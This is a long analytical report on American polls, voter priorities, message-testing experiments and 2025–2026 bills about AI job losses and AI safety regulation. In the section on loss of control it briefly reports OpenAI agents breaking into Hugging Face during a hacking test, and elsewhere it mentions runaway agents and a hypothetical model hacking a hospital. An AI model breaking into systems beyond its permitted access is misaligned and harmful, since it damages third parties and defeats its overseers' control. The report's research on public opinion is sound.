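Earlier polls found similar suspicion. In a CBS News (2026) poll on 13–15 May, 78% thought AI companies were trying to encourage people to use AI to replace human workers, among other things, though 71% thought they were encouraging its use for scientific and medical advances. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Advocates therefore had public support for regulation well before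 the layoffs of November.

### Jobs and loss of control over time

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. It has also asked twice whether AI will lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Expect fewer jobs |
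|---|---|---|
| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | – |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | – |
| August 2024 | 51% | 64% |
| June 2025 | 50% | – |
| June 2026 | 52% | 71% |

General concern about AI rose 14 points in the eight months after the release of ChatGPT and has barely moved since. The share of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose seven points in just under two years. Only 5% expected more jobs in both surveys, while the shares who expected little difference or weren't sure fell. This change is real but slow, and it came before employers blamed AI for more than 20,000 job cuts in a single month.

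There is less evidence on loss of control. Advocates credit the Seismic Foundation with finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If that is right, the public has become much less worried about the danger safety groups care about most, and more worried about jobs. But a change in the question could also produce a fall of this size. Far more people will say yes to "Are you concerned that humans might lose control of AI?" than will pick loss of control from a list as one of their main concerns. The foundation's survey covered more than 10,000 people in five countries, so a different mix of countries in the earlier survey could matter too. Without the wording and sample of both surveys, the two percentages don't establish a trend. American polls don't show an obvious collapse in concern, since about eight in ten people wanted the government to prioritise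 human control in September 2026, but those polls used a different question and can't rule one out.

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The incident might have increased public worry about AI, but the polls from before and after it aren't directly comparable. In May, 71% of Americans told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*. The Associated Press and NORC found 64% in September. The difference probably comes from the pollsters using different panels, since the break-in is unlikely to have reassured people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did repeat its own questions, but its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the second survey to between 16 June and 19 July, so nearly all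 of the fieldwork came before the public knew about the incident.

### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

In May, the political economist Andrew Hall (2026) argued in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that Americans dislike AI but don't care about it much, and that it had not reached their 20 most important issues. He cites a survey by Democratic pollster David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, in which AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue as of January. An issue that starts near zero can gain importance quickly and still matter to few people. Hall asked other pollsters whether AI had kept climbing since then, and their answer seemed to be no.

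Hall also used an April Fox News poll in which people named their most important issue in their own words. Fox put 1% of the answers in its "other" category, so he reasoned that no more than 1% could have named AI. The poll appears to be the Fox News (2026) survey of 17–20 April, which had a margin of error of three points. It reached 1,001 registered voters, so 1% is about ten people.

An open-ended question is a hard test of salience because nothing reminds respondents of AI. But Hall's inference has a gap, because an answer such as "AI is taking our jobs" might have been counted under jobs or the economy. The count could then miss the people whom economic news had reached. It is therefore better evidence that few voters rank AI itself first than that few connect AI with their top issue.

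By October, 3% of voters in an NBC News poll called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The Fox figure of 1% is also tiny, and the difference can't be read as a rise because the polls asked different samples different questions.

Distrust may be one reason AI ranks so low. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. CBS News found that majorities in every age group doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to base their vote on it, even if AI worries them.

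### The midterm elections

Data centres, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI models, came closer to deciding votes in November than any other part of the AI debate. Local ballots had 41 measures about them, most proposing bans, pauses or tighter zoning. Opponents of data centres lost two of these votes according to Reason, and one according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

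CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. That is far higher than NBC's 3%, but the questions differ. Voters can name several major factors but only one most important issue.

Data centres seem to have changed few votes between the parties. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their area but voted Republican anyway, like the 770 voters in the example. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that this was because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer separated the candidates. That's plausible, and if so, the issue would not have decided many of those races.

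On the other side, a survey of 1,000 adults in August found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, and that these opponents preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The researchers who ran it report in Talking Points Memo that opponents remained more likely to favour Democrats after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is still a correlation, since whatever makes a person dislike data centres could also make her dislike the party in power. Democrats also had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that published the result, has an interest in it, but the advantage is much larger than the two-point gap in trust on AI generally. This suggests that voters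 treat data centres as a separate question from AI.

When asked in the August survey to explain their views, 28% of people mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% broadly distrusted AI or its industry. According to Reason, electricity prices were the main concern, and anger at data centres fed a more general anger about the cost of living. The August answers don't really support the first claim, but the second fits the rest of the election. CBS News (2026) attributed the result mainly to frustration with the economy and rejection of Trump's policies, and majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial to their vote.

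None of these polls shows that AI job losses or the safety of AI models decided many votes. Data centres clearly decided local ballot measures and probably helped some Democrats at the margin. This is a mixed result for people who want to lead with economic news, because voters responded to effects of AI that they could see in their towns and on their bills, but they did so by restricting data centres rather than AI models.

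### Hall's two-point hypothesis

Hall distinguishes anxiety from backlash, which he defines as including concrete demands for punitive policies. He predicts that a real populist backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. He thinks both conditions are necessary.

Recent research on how the economy affects presidential elections suggests that the party in the White House loses about one point of the vote when unemployment rises by one percentage point. A two-point rise before 2028 could therefore reduce the Republican vote by about two points, and a loss of that size would have made Trump lose in 2024. Hall thinks a rise of five or six points, like that of the Great Recession, would very likely lead to a complete Republican defeat.

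He also explains why the effect could reach well beyond people who lose their jobs. In 1973 the economist George Stigler observed that votes swing far more with the economy than the number of people directly hurt can explain. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg later proposed that voters judge the national economy from the experiences of people like themselves, such as neighbours and others of similar age or background. If so, a nurse with a secure job might change her vote because her daughter can't find a first job.

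Hall calls the two-point figure "obviously arbitrary" and says he is speculating. The estimates come from periods when unemployment and growth moved in opposite directions, as they normally do, but he is imagining a boom in which jobs disappear. The relationship they measure has also weakened as American politics has become more polarised. He acknowledges that nobody can currently measure job losses from AI, or separate them from other losses, with much precision.

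The voting research shows that people punish the president's party for unemployment, whatever caused it, but not that they then demand rules on the industry responsible. Hall relies on a story about blame to make that link, and he has no estimate for it. The public does seem ready to believe such a story, since 71% expect fewer jobs and 78% think AI companies want to replace workers. But the demands Hall expects are bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, much heavier taxes and the break-up of large AI companies. Only the break-up comes close to addressing the development of dangerous models, and none of the demands would require anyone to test one.

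An organisation that waited for Hall's threshold might also have to wait until about 2030. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, so a two-point rise would take it to 6%. Hall reports that economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected about 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. But the official rate can miss lost jobs, so a backlash might start before it reaches 6%.

The November ballots partly tested the hypothesis, and it did not do very well. Voters in many places chose to ban data centres while unemployment was low. Such a ban is a concrete and punitive policy, because the AI industry needs these buildings. Hall had already considered the growing campaign against data centres and cited the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who sees it mostly as the usual local resistance to big construction projects. The small share of people who mentioned distrust of AI in August supports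 his view. In *AIPolitics 15*, a reply to Hall, Saunders agrees that the backlash over lost jobs hasn't arrived but thinks a cultural and political one already has.

### What officials think

Legislators may not react to news as voters do, so surveys of officials are a more direct test of how they react. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from American counties, cities and townships before and after the release of ChatGPT, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

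The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Unemployment stayed below 4% throughout, and few employers had yet blamed AI for job cuts, so officials' views changed a great deal without much economic news about AI. They probably hadn't been reading capability evaluations either, so the episode doesn't favour one kind of evidence over the other. A product that anyone could try may have influenced them more than either kind of evidence would have.

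Among officials, 48% expected AI to reduce jobs in their own communities and 17% expected it to increase them. When Hatz and colleagues asked which policies would benefit the country, 76% chose retraining and 72% chose regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Officials who expected job losses were evidently willing to support safety rules too, at least when a survey asked about both. Universal basic income was much less popular, with 24% in favour and 58% against, which supports Leicht's view that politicians would not want to introduce it.

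These answers are more than three years old, and none of the officials sat in Congress or a state legislature. Most thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. A senator with expert staff and frequent contact with lobbyists might weigh a test report quite differently. The survey is most useful as evidence that politicians' opinions can change quickly and that party affiliation had little influence on their views in 2023.

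### Why polls can't identify the news that changed minds

The jump in concern between 2022 and 2023 coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and heavy press coverage. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences on the officials they surveyed. Similarly, layoffs may have caused the rise in the share of Americans who expect fewer jobs, but AI executives were also predicting mass unemployment during those two years. Amodei, for example, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Such predictions are distinct from economic signals and capability evaluations, and may frighten people more than either.

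The September 2026 poll followed several months of news about runaway agents, calls from AI companies for a slowdown, and local fights over data centres. A single survey can't show how much each of these affected the answers. Asking people for their reasons wouldn't help much, because they tend to give whatever comes to mind, which is often the latest headline. Comparing people who follow layoff news with people who don't has a different problem, since those who already distrust AI may be more likely to read about layoffs.

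Asking the same poll questions every week would help a little to show whether layoffs or alarming AI test reports change people's views, if the two kinds of news came out months apart. In 2026 they came close together and during an election campaign. To learn which kind persuades people, a researcher has to randomly assign them to see one or the other.

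## Experiments on which messages about AI change minds

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 2,000 people to read either about a company that replaced its staff with AI or about a test in which a model broke into a computer network. The two groups will be similar in age, party and worry about AI, and they will have seen the same news that week, so any difference in their answers afterwards comes from what they read or from chance. If 55% of the first group and 50% of the second support a law on testing AI models, the layoff story did better by five points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, would run from about half a point to nine and a half, so the real advantage could be large or close to zero.

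A survey without random assignment can't isolate a message's effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard, where Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction and then joined a 35-minute conversation. Audience members estimated the probability of extinction before and after the event. Any change could mean that the argument persuaded them or that they wanted to agree with a speaker they had just met. People who choose to attend such a talk also aren't typical.

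Experiments are a limited guide to which messages matter in politics. Participants have to read the text, whereas most people never see most news stories, and researchers usually ask their questions only a few minutes later. A layoff story could change no more minds than a test report in an experiment and still matter more in politics because every newspaper prints it.

### Forecasts of lost jobs

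An early attempt found that warnings about automation had almost no effect on people's policy views. In three studies for *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, told people about the jobs that automation might destroy. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), participants kept opposing immigration and trade as before, even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs. They were also no more likely to support retraining. The warnings did change workers' beliefs about automation, as Golin and Rauh (2023) point out in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*.

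Zhang and Anil Menon later tested whether urgency would help. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) summarises their experiment with 2,440 American adults. One group received no forecast, and the others read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried, or more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts did increase concern about unemployment, but not support for any of the policies.

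If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, and a difference of less than about six points on a yes-or-no question could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result is a problem for Sterri and Skjelbred's hope that workers will mobilise before automation arrives. A deadline a year or two away didn't increase support even for limits on automation, which are much milder than the ban they want.

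Both experiments used forecasts, though, and a reader can dismiss a prediction for 2030 more easily than Procter & Gamble's announcement.

Opponents will also have their own news to cite. In *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg gave randomly chosen people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on the labour market. According to Golin and Rauh, the information was that automation had no net effect on overall employment. The study found that this made people less worried, although the response depended on what each person already believed. A legislator who hears about layoffs from a safety group may hear this information from an industry lobbyist.

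### A politician's speech about AI and work

The largest of these experiments on jobs is in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group of 3,304 read nothing. The others read three paragraphs by an invented politician and had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

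The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do some of both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave their reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three petitions matching the three statements.

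In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows changes from those levels in percentage points, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the group sizes and the reported p-values (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large).

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
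|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 (4.3 to 9.1) | +12.1 | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 (1.6 to 6.4) | +5.5 | −3.5 (−5.9 to −1.1) |
| Optimistic | −2.6 (−5.0 to −0.2) | −2.9 | −3.0 (−5.5 to −0.5) |

For every 1,000 people who read the pessimistic statement, about 67 more would want politicians to act, but there is no evidence that more would sign a petition. The experiment could have missed a change in signing of less than about two and a half percentage points. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but around 3% did.

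The experiment gives little support to the idea that economic news moves people towards frontier safety laws. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for stronger regulation, redistribution and education slightly and by similar amounts. Apparently, thinking about AI was enough to do this, and the bad news about jobs added little. "Regulation" here meant stronger rules on AI and social media, or breaking up large technology companies. Readers of the pessimistic statement supported a tax on robots more than readers of the optimistic one did, but that is a labour and tax measure rather than a frontier safety law.

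The effects also faded. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or in which policies they preferred. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen, which gave participants other things to think about.

Battiston and colleagues think their results explain why politicians have mostly avoided the subject. Parties look for issues that divide voters, but the statements tended to move people away from the views they started with and towards the balanced petition. That explanation was reasonable for late 2024, but the fight over data centres in the 2026 elections suggests that some politicians have since found a part of the subject they can campaign on.

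### When the threatened job is the reader's own

Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation, robots or AI within ten years, and the average answer was 35%. They then showed randomly chosen workers an estimate of this risk for their own occupation. The estimate was the average guess of workers surveyed in May 2020, but some participants read that it came from economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in jobs like theirs.

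Workers who saw a figure 50 to 100 percentage points above their own guess wanted an average income tax rate four points higher and a basic income roughly twice as large. Surprises that big were probably rare, since average guesses ranged from under a quarter to nearly a half across broad occupations. Bad news also made workers more inclined to join a union, but not to retrain or change occupation. Figures attributed to fellow workers affected their views on redistribution more than figures attributed to experts. Bad news made people less likely to want to vote in the next presidential election, which counts against expecting job losses to raise turnout.

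Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, report that people who worry about technology want to slow innovation but show little extra demand for compensation. This was a minority view, since most of the people they studied saw technology at work as positive and didn't want to slow its adoption. Sterri and Skjelbred would predict this preference, but Golin and Rauh's workers wanted more or less the reverse. Much of the disagreement between the two studies may come from the different remedies they offered people.

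The experiment most favourable to using economic signals is one by Anelli and colleagues (2025), which Battiston and colleagues describe. Workers watched a video of a language model performing the task they did most often in their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Advocates need this link between a threat to jobs and rules on AI itself. But the video also demonstrates what a model can do, which makes it closer to a capability evaluation than to a layoff announcement, though the viewer knows the task. A safety organisation could therefore use the method before any jobs are lost.

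Convincing voters that AI threatens jobs may not help candidates who promise to protect workers. Battiston and colleagues also cite Borwein and colleagues (2024), who found that automation and AI did not produce the same support for such candidates as offshoring did. This may be because foreign competitors are easier to resent than software.

### Which rules people choose

A conjoint experiment varies several features of a policy at once to find out which ones drive people's choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants each compared nine pairs of invented proposals, three on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation,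 came from government or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This was about four times the gap between government and firms, or between international and national rules. The gap favored safety in all seven countries, though in China it fell just short of statistical significance.

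The preference for safety was about as strong for the workplace as for policing and warfare. But people preferred that government rather than technology firms write the rules for policing and warfare, while they had no clear preference for the workplace. A frontier safety law needs a government to impose it, so campaigners who lead with jobs may make rules written by companies seem good enough. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulating AI at work, though, not about how companies build models, so the effect may not carry over to frontier safety laws.

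Before the experiment, participants also rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement did not differ significantly by occupation once Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for age, income, education and similar traits. They suggest that worry about losing work is broadly shared, not limited to people in the most exposed jobs. The result could equally mean that worry about work has little to do with wanting regulation. Researchers can't use random assignment to decide between these explanations, because they can't randomly assign people to occupations.

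People with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly, and government more strongly, than other people did. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to this group, which weakly suggests that a message that works on the public could meet more resistance in Congress.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

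The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms, which concerned participants much more throughout. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong essay, quotes a post in which Hoes listed bias, misinformation and job loss as the threats people put ahead of "sci-fi doom". The essayist objects to the phrase but welcomes the finding because it fits his view that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too.

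Hoes and Gilardi measured concern among individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that their result doesn't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two issues at once more easily than a legislative committee can hold hearings on both. Leicht's fear that jobs will push every other AI issue aside is about the committee, so the experiment doesn't answer it.

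### Jobs or extinction first

Some advocates conclude that safety groups should stop opening their messages with human extinction. Their best evidence is a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage motivated people most and was set at 100 on the study's index. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and human extinction came last with 14.

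Job loss scored far higher than extinction, as McCoy of Humans First would expect. It scored well below environmental damage, although people often name job loss first when pollsters ask what worries them about AI. The trial therefore gives no special support to building a campaign around economic news. The scores show only how the harms rank, not how many people would act on each, and the results come from one country in one month. During the fieldwork, a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok was in the news, and participants' written comments turned to child safety.

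So the advice holds up fairly well for a group that wants the public to sign petitions, but less well as a general rule. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about other harms. Hatz and colleagues also cite a study in which American voters rated AI's society-wide risks as both more likely and more serious than AI experts did, which suggests that these voters don't find the subject absurd.

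The choice between jobs and extinction also leaves out much of what capability evaluations measure, such as the ability to hack. A report that a model broke into a hospital's computers would have a victim and a culprit, and a law could plausibly prevent the next case. People who dismiss extinction as science fiction might take such a report seriously, and respondents to the October poll ranked hacking above job losses as a danger. None of these experiments compared a report like this with news of layoffs.

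### The experiment nobody has reported

A direct test would have one group read several economic signals, such as the monthly count of AI-attributed layoffs or a large company's job cuts, and another read several results from capability evaluations. A third group would read both, and a fourth would read something unrelated. Each kind of news needs several examples because one gripping layoff story could persuade more people than one dull test report even if economic news is not more persuasive in general. The texts should match in length, source and seriousness.

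The questions afterwards would have to ask about frontier safety laws separately from labour and tax measures, which most of these researchers had no reason to do. Participants should say whether they support a law requiring tests of the most capable models, whether they support better unemployment benefits, and which they would want Congress to pass if it had time for only one. They should also get the chance to do something that takes effort, such as writing to their representative, and should answer the questions again a month or two later. If about half of people support a measure to begin with, reliably detecting a difference of three percentage points between two groups takes around 4,400 people in each, or about 17,500 across four groups.

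Running the same test on lawmakers is much harder because there are so few of them. Even if all 535 congressional offices took part and were split into only two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. State legislatures have many more members, but most would probably ignore the invitation. Other busy professionals have taken part in this kind of study. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, randomly showed 2,000 American and British managers a video about AI's productivity benefits, a video about the jobs it displaces, or a placebo, to study how managers affect the adoption of AI. It would be worth testing the productivity and job-loss messages separately on legislators too, since they may welcome the first and fear the second.

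A group that already briefs legislators, as ControlAI does in Britain, could run a cheaper version. It could randomly choose whether to open each meeting with layoffs or with a test result, end every meeting with the same request, and count how many legislators agree after each opening.

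## What lawmakers proposed after news of layoffs and revenue

Nobody has run that experiment on legislators, but they introduced many bills about AI and work in 2025 and 2026 and usually gave reasons for them. Those reasons are imperfect evidence, because a senator's press office chooses figures that make a bill sound urgent, which may not be the ones that persuaded the senator. The dates and contents of the bills are more reliable, because they show which news came first and what legislators wanted to do about it.

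### From Amodei's forecast to the first bill

Amodei forecast in May 2025 that losses of entry-level white-collar jobs could come within one to five years. The forecast was widely reported, but Luka (2025) observed in *Weaponizing AGI* that federal and state governments had been slow to help the workers most at risk. Also in May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which senators later removed.

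*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists six bills introduced in Congress between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on the labour market. The first was introduced on 5 November 2025, more than five months after the forecast.

On 28 October, Amazon said it would cut as many as 14,000 corporate jobs and take advantage of AI. Eight days later, Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Newsio's *New bipartisan bill would require companies to report AI job losses* (2025) ran under a photograph of an Amazon office. The senators probably didn't draft the bill in eight days, so Amazon's news may have affected when they announced it but probably didn't give them the idea.

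Hawley argued for the bill in Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). He said that AI was already replacing American workers, and that experts expected it to push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, the same range Amodei had given. Amodei's forecast did become part of the case for a bill, but only when Hawley could also point to real job cuts.

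The Senate version of the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had dismissed, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. The department would choose which private companies also had to report.

Suppose a listed insurer dismisses 200 claims handlers in January because software now does their work, and leaves another 50 posts empty for the same reason. Under the bill, it would report both numbers by the end of April, and the department would publish them by the end of May. Challenger's monthly count could have picked up the dismissals by early February, but it would have missed the 50 empty posts. The bill would therefore give legislators slower but more complete figures than they have now.

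The Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The bill and similar proposals had stalled by October 2026, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, which summarises a New York Times report. Republicans had mostly followed Trump in preferring to leave AI alone.

### Counting jobs and retraining workers

The six bills GovAI reviewed mainly aim to improve data on AI and work or to pay for training. Four have sponsors from both parties, and the other two have only Democratic sponsors.

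| Bill | Introduced | Sponsors | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | November 2025 | Both parties | Quarterly reports on jobs lost and gained because of AI |
| Workforce of the Future Act | December 2025 | Democrats | A federal study and $250 million in grants for education and training |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | December 2025 | Both parties | New survey questions, and disclosure when AI was a factor in a mass layoff |
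| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act | February 2026 | Democrats | Support for training programmes |
| AI Workforce Training Act | February 2026 | Both parties | A tax credit for employers who train their workers |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Early 2026 | Both parties | A commission that would write two reports in 13 months |

The sponsors talked mostly about AI's future effects on jobs. FedScoop's *Amid AI boom, Senate Democrats eye agency-led push to protect workers* reports that the three Democrats behind the Workforce of the Future Act cited an MIT study finding that AI could replace nearly 12% of the workforce. That figure describes what AI might be able to do, so it is closer to a capability evaluation than to a count of people out of work. One of the three, Lisa Blunt Rochester, also said that AI was already contributing to layoffs. Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce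 receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) discussed that month's bills alongside a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 6% to 7% of workers.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), which announced the tax credit, emphasised how fast AI was progressing. Warner, who also sponsored the commission, told MeriTalk that the changes were certainly coming and that the only question was whether the country was prepared.

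GovAI doubts that the measures would be enough. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI, and whether pilots, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if AI affects work more quickly or severely than earlier technologies did.

Members of Congress kept introducing similar bills after GovAI's period ended. In June, Senator Mark Kelly and the Republicans Jim Banks and Todd Young proposed the AI DATA Act. Former heads of the Bureau of Labor Statistics praised the bill's improvements to federal surveys in Kelly's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*. Warner and the Republican Ted Budd proposed a Workforce Transparency Act, under which companies could volunteer data on how their staff use AI. In July, Warner proposed the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would create a board to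 support training.

In the clearest case of a legislator responding to layoffs, California state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 951 on 2 February 2026, citing recent announcements that tens of thousands of jobs would be lost to automation. The bill would make employers give 90 days' notice of AI-related layoffs or hiring reductions that affect at least 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever is less, according to IECN's *Senator Reyes Unveils SB 951 Requiring 90-Day Notice to Workers*. State law already requires 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. The bill would also let dismissed workers bid for other jobs at the company.

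### Taxing AI companies

Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill he introduced on 18 June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the bill as giving the public half of the country's largest AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock, in shares, into a public fund. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, according to his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. At Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American.

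Sanders told reporters about predictions of massive job losses, and also raised privacy and children's mental health, according to Fortune (2026). His summary starts with inequality, putting the wealth of the eight richest Americans, all of whom it calls AI oligarchs, at more than $2.9 trillion. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had suggested public wealth funds. Those proposals were milder than his, and much of the job-loss forecast had also come from AI companies.

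Senator Mark Kelly's proposal took longer to develop. He published a roadmap in September 2025, and his *Kelly Releases AI for America* supported it with forecasts of 12 million job transitions by 2030 and rapid growth in data centres' demand for power. A year later he introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would tax technology companies to pay for an AI Horizon Fund, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The money would go to training, paid work that leads to a credential, and more help for people who lose their jobs.

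Senator Mark Kelly's office claimed that AI was already changing the economy. But in his *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the technologist Jason Goldman praised the bill for protecting workers "before the disruption hits", and Erika McEntarfer, a former commissioner of labour statistics, spoke of AI's potential disruption. The president of the Teamsters union also supported the bill. The bill's backers wanted money in place before large layoffs, which is a different aim from using layoffs to win rules on AI models.

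### Hall's state bills and his verdict in May

For *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall also examined state legislatures, using AI coding agents to collect the AI bills that legislators had proposed or passed over three years. Many dealt with immediate subjects, especially child safety and schools. Most of the labour bills limited how employers could monitor workers or use software to decide whom to hire and dismiss.

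Democrats' bills were mostly about surveillance and automated decisions, while Republicans' bills were more often about collecting data, encouraging companies to report effects on jobs, and planning for future workforce needs. The split is similar in Congress. Biometric Update's *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace* describes the limits on workplace surveillance and dismissal by software that the Democrats Edward Markey and Brian Schatz support. The Republicans Hawley, Banks and Budd have all put their names to data bills. The parties seem able to agree most easily on measurement, perhaps because it costs employers little.

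Hall concluded in May 2026 that no state or federal bill both considered the vast displacement that technology leaders were predicting and took populist action. That was a fair description of the bills he had seen, but Sanders's bill made it out of date within weeks. The bill would take half of each large AI company through a tax and force companies to separate their AI operations from their other businesses. Hall expected the demands of a real backlash to include heavier taxes and structural intervention.

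Other bills followed in the autumn. One by Greg Casar and other House Democrats would tax large AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). Ron Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if joblessness jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Both bills, like Kelly's, address large-scale job loss, though better unemployment benefits are hardly populist.

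Unemployment was only about 4.2% in September 2026 and had not come close to rising the two points that Hall thought would set off a backlash. Lawmakers introduced such bills anyway, which counts against his timing, though a senator can introduce a bill without public demand for it. None of the federal bills appears to have become law, and any that don't pass will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

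### Forecasts, layoffs and revenue

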